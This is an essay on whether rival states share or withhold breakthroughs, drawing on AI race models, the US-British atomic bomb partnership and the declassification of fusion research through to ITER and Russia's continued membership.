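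When the prize for being first is large, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A laggard far behind can't force the leader to offer anything, and one that is nearly level presumably thinks it has a good chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, some laggards leave a risky technology alone until they catch up, so sharing can also lead them to take it up by helping them catch up.

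### Showing what one can do

A state can reveal that it has a capability without revealing how it works. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) collects the reasons economists have found for doing so. A competitor may want to signal strength and commitment, scare cautious rivals out of the race, or establish prior art, a public record that stops anyone else from patenting the idea.

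Demonstrating a breakthrough helps rivals, because proof that something works is useful information. In one model that the 2016 paper reviews, a firm's early success always helps its opponent, since it shows that the problem is easier than either firm had thought. That result assumes that no firm can hide a success.

Some states have hidden their breakthroughs. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, which put secrecy ahead of speed. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Foreign governments were suspicious, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but they didn't know how far the programme had got, and no race followed. Khrushchev fared much worse by boasting about his missiles without proof, which provoked the American build-up he had hoped to discourage.

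These cases suggest that a state with a long lead should prove it, so that its rivals give up, while a state with a narrow lead should keep quiet. But if every state followed this rule, rivals would learn to take silence as a sign of a narrow lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows, so they can compare secrecy with openness but can't predict which a government will choose.

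Disclosure can also make restraint possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, new AI stays hidden for a time. When the danger is intermediate, mutual restraint breaks down if this delay is too long, though restraint can survive any delay if the danger is high enough. Two governments that wanted to slow down would therefore gain by promptly telling each other what their best systems can do, even if they kept all the technical details secret.

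### Which kinds of openness tighten the race

Bostrom separates openness about science and code from openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about goals, since competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners on safety. Openness about capabilities could help or harm, because it helps society prepare but may speed up the race.

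His main worry is sharing science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. The leader then can't pause without risking its lead. If an AI needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, a less careful team may overtake the leader during that time. The leader also couldn't use a safe version that ran a hundred times slower without falling behind.

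Gan's model led to the opposite conclusion, that publishing findings about capabilities would slow the labs down. But that result depends on labs releasing everything at once, whereas Bostrom describes a race in which someone can still take a decisive last step alone. The partial openness that labs practise looks more like Bostrom's case.

A state loses little by sharing ideas long before the final stage of the race, because they would probably have spread by then anyway. But early sharing doesn't commit a laboratory to sharing later if it can stop publishing whenever it likes. For example, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes AI research as having moved within several years from very open to much more secretive.

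Shared algorithms make chips relatively more important. A country with far more chips gives up its advantage in algorithms when its companies publish them, but it keeps its advantage in chips.

### How each technology leaks

A state gains by withholding a breakthrough only if it stays secret. Someone who steals a copy of an AI model's weights has the finished product, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A company can make distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs, harder by watching for suspicious customers, but it can't rule it out while it sells access to the model. Bostrom points out that researchers and interns also carry ideas with them when they change jobs, and someone who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer from repeating them.

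*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on role-playing games in which stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves. This shows what the players thought would benefit them, which is weaker evidence than a count of real thefts. Stolen weights also quickly become less valuable as newer models surpass them, and the thief still needs chips to run the stolen model.

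Fusion ideas also leak through papers and staff. A physicist can take a better way of controlling a plasma to another country in a notebook. Copying a power plant is harder because it requires factories that can make superconducting tape, which carries very large currents without resistance when cold, and wind it into magnets that withstand enormous forces.

A copied fusion plant also needs tritium. A plant releasing one gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous running. The world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, and about 5.5% of it decays each year. Without a working blanket to breed more, the copied plant would soon run out of fuel. However, better factories protect an inventor only against countries with weaker ones, and the history of solar panels suggests that China would not be one of them.

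A state that shares fusion technology can change its mind more easily than one that releases an AI model's weights. Once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer threaten to cut off the recipient. A fusion leader can publish its physics and still withhold magnets, tritium and training if the other side breaks an agreement. Selling access to an AI model over the internet gives the seller similar control, though buyers keep whatever they have already distilled from the model.

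### Safety research that rivals could share

Safety research looks like the easiest thing to share because an AI accident could harm both countries, but some of it also makes AI more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can improve the model's performance as well as its safety.

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of safety work. For each, they ask whether joint work would push the whole frontier forward or help the rival in particular, and whether it could expose other national secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They conclude that the first two areas in this table suit cooperation better than the last two.

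| Area | Help to a rival's AI | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about an AI system or its chips | Little, if both sides already know what is being claimed | Inspectors could learn about security, or a hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Protocols: shared rules and good practice | Little, since they write down common knowledge | States may bend the rules to favour their own companies |
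| Infrastructure: shared software and computing | Possible, since the same tools can help build stronger AI | Backdoors, misuse, or exposure of national systems |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Possible, if testers share ways of getting the best out of a model | Tests of hacking ability could reveal sensitive information |

Verification methods are good candidates for sharing because they confirm a known claim and need not uncover anything new. A method for checking how much computing went into a training run doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let members fly aircraft over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluation methods are riskier to share because testers look for ways to get a model's best performance. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results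 on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction in their standing prompts.

The list has weaknesses, several of which Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. Building a check into chips could require deep knowledge of the other side's hardware, which neither government wants to reveal. A rival might also plant a backdoor in the checking system. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the system in public and paying people to find flaws, which lowers that risk but doesn't remove it. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification, can't yet handle language models.

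They also leave the benefits of cooperating in each area for later work, so "suitable" means only that cooperation is less risky. Shared protocols may be safe to discuss mainly because they reveal little. The verdicts are researchers' judgements, not results from actual joint projects.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes it much harder politically for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Even so, the case for cooperating on verification is stronger than for the other areas. Stafford and Trager find that sharing bargains can hold even when the two sides can't monitor each other perfectly. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, long delays in seeing a rival's progress can undermine restraint when the danger is moderate. A verification method that the two governments developed together could shorten those delays and earn more trust from both.

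## The atomic bomb: how allies shared a secret and then stopped

The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb as partners during the Second World War. Within a year of dropping it on Japan, the United States had stopped sharing most of what it knew with Britain, and it resumed large-scale sharing only in 1958. An ally should be the easiest partner to share with, since a state has little reason to fear an ally's gains. The surviving agreements and memoranda help explain why the United States stopped anyway.

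### Britain's early lead

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee scientists at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need only "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. An earlier published estimate was 44 tons. The British MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was practical, and Britain sent its report to Washington.

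The Americans badly needed the British report. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the US programme had gone two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, which is the only kind of uranium bomb that works. With slow neutrons, heat drives the uranium apart before most of it has reacted. The head of the American programme filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

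Britain had little reason to withhold its research from the United States. It feared a German bomb, and it could not easily build huge factories in wartime within range of German bombers. It also didn't yet know how large the factories would have to be. The MAUD committee estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that.

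### The bargain at Quebec

By late 1942 the Americans needed British help less. In December, according to Wikipedia's article on the Quebec Agreement, President Roosevelt limited the information Britain received to what it could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project. Prime Minister Churchill won back a partnership on 19 August 1943, but on American terms.

Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the United States and Britain promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange results fully. The two countries would share information about building and running large plants only if it helped to finish the bomb sooner and a joint Combined Policy Committee approved. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits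 beyond what the US president considered fair. In Grieco's formula, that concession lowered W, the partner's gain, which made the deal easier for Washington to accept.

The preamble to the wartime agreement gave speed and the waste of duplicating plants as the reasons for pooling effort. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They also rejected telling the world about the bomb, and ordered enquiries into the activities of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Ord reports that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but that Churchill refused outright.

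### A promise with two meanings

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal US history by Arneson, a State Department adviser, is the best guide to the quarrel.

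The common enemy was gone, and Britain had decided to build its own reactors to make plutonium, the other material for bombs. American officials hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and had earned the information. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it.

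Washington gave another reason for refusing. It was about to propose sharing atomic energy with all countries under international control, and it argued that a new arrangement with Britain would have to go on record at the United Nations and could spoil the talks there.

That offer began as a report by a State Department committee, with advice from Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report's approach to enforcement as one of openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. The financier Bernard Baruch changed this before he presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban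 and destroy the weapons before settling the controls.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that any one of several causes was enough to defeat the plan, including conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. They caution that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. In their account, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946. The talks may have been a sincere reason to keep Britain waiting in April, but not by the end of the summer.

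### The McMahon Act and the uranium trade

On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which was to be released "with the utmost liberality" that policy allowed. Congress replaced it with a section on the "control" of information. The new section created a category, restricted data, that covered the making of atomic weapons and nuclear fuel and applied to an idea from the moment someone had it.

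Even industrial information could go abroad only after Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and after the Baruch Plan failed, no such safeguards were in sight. Fear of spies also hardened opinion. While Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, because the White House had kept it secret from them.

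Britain still had uranium ore to bargain with. In July 1946 the two governments had agreed to split new ore equally, and ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947. According to Arneson, it wanted the British stockpile, a good share of the ore from the Belgian Congo, and British help in obtaining more from South Africa. An agreement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas but lost the Quebec Agreement, and with it the right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less in practice than Britain wanted, and blames the 1946 act.

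### What Soviet spies learned

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Soviet spies had been reading the allies' work almost from the start. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about when American scientists were learning of it. In 1943 spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. Soviet physicists had ruled out such a reactor because they had considered only mixing the uranium evenly through the material that slows the neutrons. Once they knew it was possible, they soon found that it would work with the uranium set in lumps in a lattice.

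Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist whom Britain sent to Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. He left the laboratory in August 1946, the month Truman signed the act. By then, Moscow already had much of the information that the act barred Americans from sharing with Britain. Fuchs's spying showed that sharing with an ally opens another route for leaks, but Americans at Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also spying.

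Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. In 1945 the US government released an official account of the project, then removed from its second printing a sentence about a problem that can stall reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and found the missing sentence. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built for an affordable sum, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it.

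### Britain's way back

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) loosened the law a little in October 1951, allowing some restricted data to go to other nations if the president approved and a congressional committee was told. Britain still went on alone, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusion, in 1957.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed that month to pool more of their countries' scientific work. In July 1958 Congress let the government share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. That September governments also made most of their fusion research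 public.

Sputnik made a strong ally more valuable to the United States. Britain's own tests had also made secrecy nearly pointless, because the United States could no longer keep Britain from getting the hydrogen bomb, and British scientists had results of their own to trade. But sharing on these terms set an awkward precedent, because an ally could get American bomb designs only after showing that it could build a bomb without them. Any ally that wanted the designs therefore had a reason to start its own programme.

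### What secrecy bought, and what it cost

Ord gives the dates at which each country first tested the weapons:

| Country | Fission bomb | Years behind the US | Hydrogen bomb | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | | 1952 | |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

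The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its power from fission. If the Soviet hydrogen bomb is dated from the 1955 test instead, it came three years after the American one.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have given the United States a lead of five or six years instead of four. Postwar American secrecy probably delayed the Soviets far less, perhaps by only months, because the main designs had already leaked. Most of the lead came from factories and people. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, while the Soviet programme had about 50 in 1943. Secrecy may have delayed France and China longer, since neither had spies as good as the Soviet Union's, but no estimate separates that effect from the effect of their smaller budgets.

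When the sharing stopped, however, Britain had to build its own reactors and separation plants, a duplication the Quebec Agreement had called wasteful. It also lost a partner who could catch its errors. During the war, British scientists mismeasured graphite and wrongly rejected it for reactors until the Americans corrected them. German scientists made the same mistake and never found out. The damage to trust is harder to measure, but it probably strengthened the British case for an independent bomb, which Washington had hoped to discourage.

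### A Manhattan Project for AI

The first of ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was the "Manhattan Project-like program" that Katzke and Futerman argued against. The commission defined artificial general intelligence as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. It did not say what allies would receive. All 12 members approved the report.

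The US government has adopted the Manhattan Project's name more readily than its model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Genesis Mission followed that November. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* describes the mission as industrial policy, in which the government chooses company partners first and settles who owns the results later. In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares this to Roosevelt's decision to hand the bomb project to the army in 1942. But according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will coordinate policy rather than run a laboratory. Its first task is to write a report within 120 days.

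The clearest difference from the 1940s is who owns the technology. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and ran the bomb project. Congress could therefore move the whole project to a new commission in 1946 and classify its knowledge. Today the executives of private companies decide when to release a frontier model, a power Gibbons compares to a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A law like the McMahon Act would now have to impose secrecy on firms that depend on customers and investors abroad.

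Those firms also have far more to lose from secrecy. In 1943 Churchill could let the American president decide Britain's fair share of the industrial benefits of atomic energy because nobody knew what they were worth. AI already earns money around the world, so an ally today would be unlikely to accept such terms.

AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was. Ord guesses that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak key AI ideas within about two months to two years. The Soviet Union had the plutonium bomb's design in 1945 but still needed four years to build one, partly because it had to find uranium and build a reactor. The only comparable obstacle to using a stolen AI model is getting chips, AI's closest equivalent to uranium. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but they could not keep a monopoly because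 poorer ore is common. Soviet leaders also learned of the attempt to monopolize uranium and could take it as proof that their allies were working against them. Advanced chips are harder to replace than high-grade ore, so controls on them may work for longer, but they could cause similar resentment.

Finally, a test could show that the atomic bomb worked, but AI improves by degrees, so there may be no day on which a bloc knows it has won and its members start to reconsider what they share. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a state can survive an attack and strike back, and that AI has no visible point at which further progress becomes similarly less useful.

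The lack of a finishing line also makes it harder to know how close the race is, which was difficult even for the bomb's builders. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to take risks, including what they saw as a small chance of setting fire to the atmosphere in the first test. The paper also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people called it a "Sputnik moment", though later analysis suggested that its performance had been predictable from existing trends. Washington cannot check on a Chinese laboratory the way it could check on the Germans in 1944, when American agents followed the army into Europe to find out how far they had got.

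## How fusion research went from secret to shared

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began in secret their research on controlled fusion, which releases energy slowly enough to run a power station. They opened this research to one another in September 1958.

### Programmes in code

The first fusion reactor planned in the Soviet Union was meant to make material for nuclear bombs. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) describes how Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm, who were designing the Soviet hydrogen bomb, proposed in 1950 to hold hot plasma in a magnetic ring. Sakharov calculated that the machine could make up to 100 grams of tritium a day, or about 8 kilograms of uranium-233. He noted that burning the uranium in an ordinary reactor would yield far more energy than the fusion.

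On 25 March 1951, while the proposal was still waiting for a decision, President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that a physicist in a secret laboratory there had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but Stalin approved the Soviet programme within six weeks. In the United States, the same news led the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to invent the stellarator, a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with external coils alone. By July he had a government contract.

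Soviet fusion reports used code words, such as "goo" for plasma and "altitude" for temperature. Vitaly Shafranov worked on the programme from 1952 but could not read Sakharov's and Tamm's founding papers until 1958. British secrecy was milder, but the physicist James Chadwick still found extra money for a colleague's work on electrical discharges without telling him that the purpose was fusion, according to *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993).

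All three countries spent years on the pinch, which squeezes plasma with the magnetic field of the plasma's own current, and struggled with the same instabilities. But each also developed its own kind of ring-shaped device, and the Soviet one was the tokamak. Teams that could not read each other's papers were less likely to settle early on one design.

### Harwell and Geneva

By 1955 the Soviet programme was stuck, with plasmas no hotter than about 300,000 degrees. Igor Kurchatov, who ran Soviet nuclear research, first described the work to scientists from other Soviet institutes at a classified conference. Early in 1956, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008), he urged his government to declassify all of it. He argued that fusion power was strictly peaceful and that the task was so large that it needed international cooperation.

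On 26 April 1956, while accompanying Khrushchev on a state visit, Kurchatov lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory. He showed equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs, but ITER's *60 years ago* says the talk revealed nothing new, because the British and Americans had been doing similar experiments. He spoke about pinches, which had already disappointed his own laboratory. Moscow therefore gave away little that it expected to need, yet the lecture put pressure on the West to reply in kind. Within a week, a member of Parliament asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). Many Western officials, especially in Washington, suspected that the lecture was a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets.

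According to ITER, archives and memoirs give no satisfactory explanation for Kurchatov's openness. In ITER's view, he probably believed that no single nation had enough resources to develop fusion, and there are some signs that he enjoyed showing the British that Soviet science was at least level with theirs.

The British also wanted prestige. In January 1958 Harwell announced that its ZETA machine had heated plasma to about 3 million degrees, and its director, John Cockcroft, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" it had produced controlled fusion. The announcement was wrong. In Moscow, Shafranov and a colleague tried to work out ZETA's design from newspaper reports and decided it resembled a tokamak. When the journal *Nature* arrived, they saw they had guessed wrong, but their calculations helped with the design of a new Soviet tokamak, T-3.

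On 30 August 1958 the United States and Britain announced that they had declassified their fusion programmes, as The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) reported. The Soviet Union released its papers too. At a United Nations conference in Geneva that September, scientists from 11 countries submitted 109 fusion papers, 65 of them American, 14 Soviet and 9 British. The United States sent four real fusion machines to the exhibition. Its delegates declared that fusion ideas should never again be "born classified", as they had been under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act.

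Openness nearly led the field to abandon its best design, the tokamak. Spitzer's stellarator so impressed Kurchatov that he pressed Natan Yavlinsky, who was building the T-3 tokamak, to build a stellarator instead. Yavlinsky asked Shafranov and a colleague to compare the two designs. They answered that a tokamak of the same length holds a thicker plasma, which the walls disturb less, and carries a larger current, which was then the only way to heat the plasma. Work on T-3 continued.

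### A British thermometer in Moscow

For the next ten years most machines leaked plasma far too quickly. Many physicists feared that Bohm diffusion, a formula for the leak, held for every magnetic machine, which would have made a power plant hopeless. In 1965 Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, reported that his tokamaks held plasma almost ten times longer than the formula allowed, but Spitzer was not convinced. Many physicists also doubted the Soviet team's 1968 report that T-3 had reached about 10 million degrees and confined its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds, ten times longer than any other type of machine.

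Artsimovich then invited the British to check. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how five men from the Culham laboratory set up five tonnes of equipment in Moscow in the spring of 1969. They cut windows into the machine, fired a laser through the plasma and recorded the light its electrons scattered. Moving electrons shift the colour of the light, so the hotter the plasma, the wider the spread of colours. The amount of scattered light gives the density. The Soviet figure was an average over the whole plasma, and sceptics suspected that a few very fast electrons had inflated it, whereas the laser measured ordinary electrons at one spot.

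By early August the team had measured about 88 plasma shots. Their *Nature* paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), gives temperatures from roughly 1 million to 10 million degrees, which agreed with other methods wherever the team could compare them directly.

Other laboratories trusted the result because the British had a competing programme, their own instrument and no reason to favour the Soviet Union. Princeton immediately decided to turn its largest stellarator into a tokamak, and six months later the converted machine matched T-3. Laboratories in France, Japan and Germany also took up tokamaks, and several American and European laboratories ended other lines of research. Rivals could check Artsimovich's claim, unlike Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, and it persuaded them to adopt the Soviet design.

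The Soviet Union also lost its lead through this openness. A new Soviet tokamak and a new Princeton one both started up in 1975, and by 1978 the Princeton machine had reached about 80 million degrees. Moscow's openness had limits. When American physicists secured a prize for their Soviet colleague Mikhail Ioffe, his superiors made him refuse it.

### From a summit to a building site

Nixon and Brezhnev agreed in 1973 to cooperate on fusion as a way of easing tension. According to ITER (2025), this led to INTOR, a joint study of a large tokamak. National teams met in Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design phase. Reagan and Gorbachev first met in November 1985, and the last item in their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion.

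Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1986 to design the machine together, and Asia Times dates the approval of the final design to 2001. The United States had left by then, after Congress stopped paying the American share in 1998. The earlier design would have cost about $10 billion, and the remaining partners roughly halved that by shrinking the machine and giving up the aim of a plasma that would burn without outside heating. The United States came back in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined. India joined in 2005, and all seven members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006.

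The American exit suggests that rivalry had helped to hold the project together. Reagan and Gorbachev had wanted a symbol of better relations, but Congress had less reason to pay for one after the Soviet Union collapsed. The terms were very good for China, which in 2003 was far behind in tokamaks and could get all the results for about a tenth of the cost.

### Paying in parts

Europe covers 45.6% of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members cover 9.1% each. The members provide nine-tenths of this as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. In return, each member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates.

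In practice, ITER members with strong manufacturing get more out of shared designs and results than those without it. Asia Times reports that China has absorbed European tokamak technology through ITER while becoming one of the project's main suppliers.

Contributing parts instead of money is meant to spread manufacturing skill, because each member's companies learn by building something difficult. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, has nine sectors. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that European companies made five of them and South Korea made four, and that the Europeans drew on Korean experience.

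Sharing the work also makes ITER awkward to build. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which summarises an article in *The Economist*, cites the ITER scholar Michel Claessens on how the work was divided. Every country insisted on making critical components, so six members make parts of the magnets and three share the exhaust system. A single supplier might have been cheaper, but few parliaments would fund a factory in another country.

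### Late and over budget

The members first hoped to finish ITER in 2016, and later moved its first plasma to 2025. Under the 2024 plan, research will start in 2034 and full fusion operation, with a burning plasma, in 2039. ITER is then meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power at a gain of 10, for 400 seconds at a time. By 2039, SPARC in Massachusetts and BEST, a Chinese tokamak in Hefei, may already have studied burning plasmas.

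ITER's managers blame the pandemic, delays in making parts that nobody had made before, and faulty components. One fault was in the thermal shield, which protects the very cold magnets from heat. According to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), engineers found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in its cooling pipes after leak tests in 2021. They decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out an installed section of the reactor. The latest delay adds about €5 billion to the cost.

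Estimates of ITER's total cost vary widely. Asia Times reports a budget of €6 billion when construction began, a 2021 ITER figure of about €22 billion, and a US Department of Energy estimate of up to $65 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the rise at $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. Members mostly pay their own manufacturers, so no single set of accounts shows what everyone has spent.

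Progress has been steadier since the new plan. By October 2026, six of the nine sectors were in place and all the main components of the reactor core had arrived.

### Why Russia is still a member

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union shut Russian state institutions out of its research programmes. Russia stayed in ITER, and that November it shipped a nine-metre magnet to France, as Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) reported. In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked how Europe could end its dependence on Russia in the project. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that Dan Jørgensen, the EU energy commissioner, replied that a state can leave only by its own choice. The 2006 ITER agreement contains no procedure for expelling a member. Any member except Europe, the host, can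 withdraw after ten years, but it still owes its share of construction.

Russia also makes equipment the project needs, including switchgear for the magnets and gyrotrons, which heat plasma with microwaves. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, told *The Economist* that no member's parts are indispensable but that finding substitutes could cause delays.

The ties have grown closer this year. ITER (2026) reports that on 4 June Barabaschi signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in St Petersburg, covering exchange of scientific information, joint research, training and shared supervision of doctoral students. RusCable's *АО «НИИЭФА» заключило соглашение с международной организацией ИТЭР о начале работ* (2026) reports that in November a Russian state institute agreed to send specialists to commission its equipment from 2027 to 2031. An executive at the institute said that sanctions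 had made the negotiations long and difficult. Prime's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026) reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, the Kurchatov Institute's president, said on 2 December that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management.

Critics in European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) call this a sanctions exception for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. They have a point, since the head of Russia's ITER office says Russia will use the experience of commissioning the equipment in its own fusion projects. ITER membership has depended more on treaties than on good relations between countries. Britain, whose scientists confirmed the Soviet result in 1969, lost its place when it left Euratom, the European nuclear body through which it took part, and ITER now signs no new contracts with British companies.

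### Which reasons for openness still hold

Governments began sharing their fusion research when fusion power looked distant. In 1951, soon after they had begun work on the hydrogen bomb, a reactor seemed within reach and they kept the research secret. By 1958 they had been failing for years. After the Geneva conference a senior IAEA official wrote that "industrial fusion" was "very far away" and that only a complete exchange of information could speed it up. The ZETA episode fits this pattern less well, because Britain published when it thought it was close. But Britain was announcing what it saw as a triumph, and it expected credit more than it feared imitation.

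Investors and ministers now believe that distance has shrunk. The IAEA estimates that total private investment rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, and most companies in a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. Jørgensen wants the European Union to be first to commercialise fusion. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, sees signs of a new race as commercial use approaches, according to Vzglyad's *Глава Росатома Лихачев назвал Россию одним из лидеров мировой термоядерной гонки* (2026). However, companies that need investors have an incentive to be optimistic, and Rosatom itself plans for industrial use in the 2050s.

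Tokamaks also had little direct military use once both sides had the hydrogen bomb and ordinary reactors to make material for it. Laser fusion is a good test of this explanation because it was just as far from producing electricity but closely related to weapons, and the United States kept much of that work secret until 1993. The military reason for openness still holds for tokamaks. A fusion plant's neutrons could make bomb material, as Sakharov calculated, but a state that wants a bomb has easier ways to get that material.

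Cost was a much bigger reason for ITER than for Geneva, since the experiments of the 1950s were small. Cost is now the weakest of the three reasons. Stronger magnets allow smaller tokamaks, so a private company can build SPARC and China can build BEST without foreign partners. Sharing the cost still makes sense for the blanket and materials tests, which few investors want to fund. ITER has also begun to help private developers by opening its simulation software and preparing a handbook of its design. Those companies can use both without publishing anything of their own.

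## Who is ahead: what the measurements show

A government's choice between sharing and secrecy starts with its belief about who is ahead. Estimates of the American lead in AI range from almost nothing to about eight months. Fusion has no power plants to compare, so the evidence consists of experiments, budgets and promises.

### From test scores to months

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. By this index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. In Epoch AI's data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

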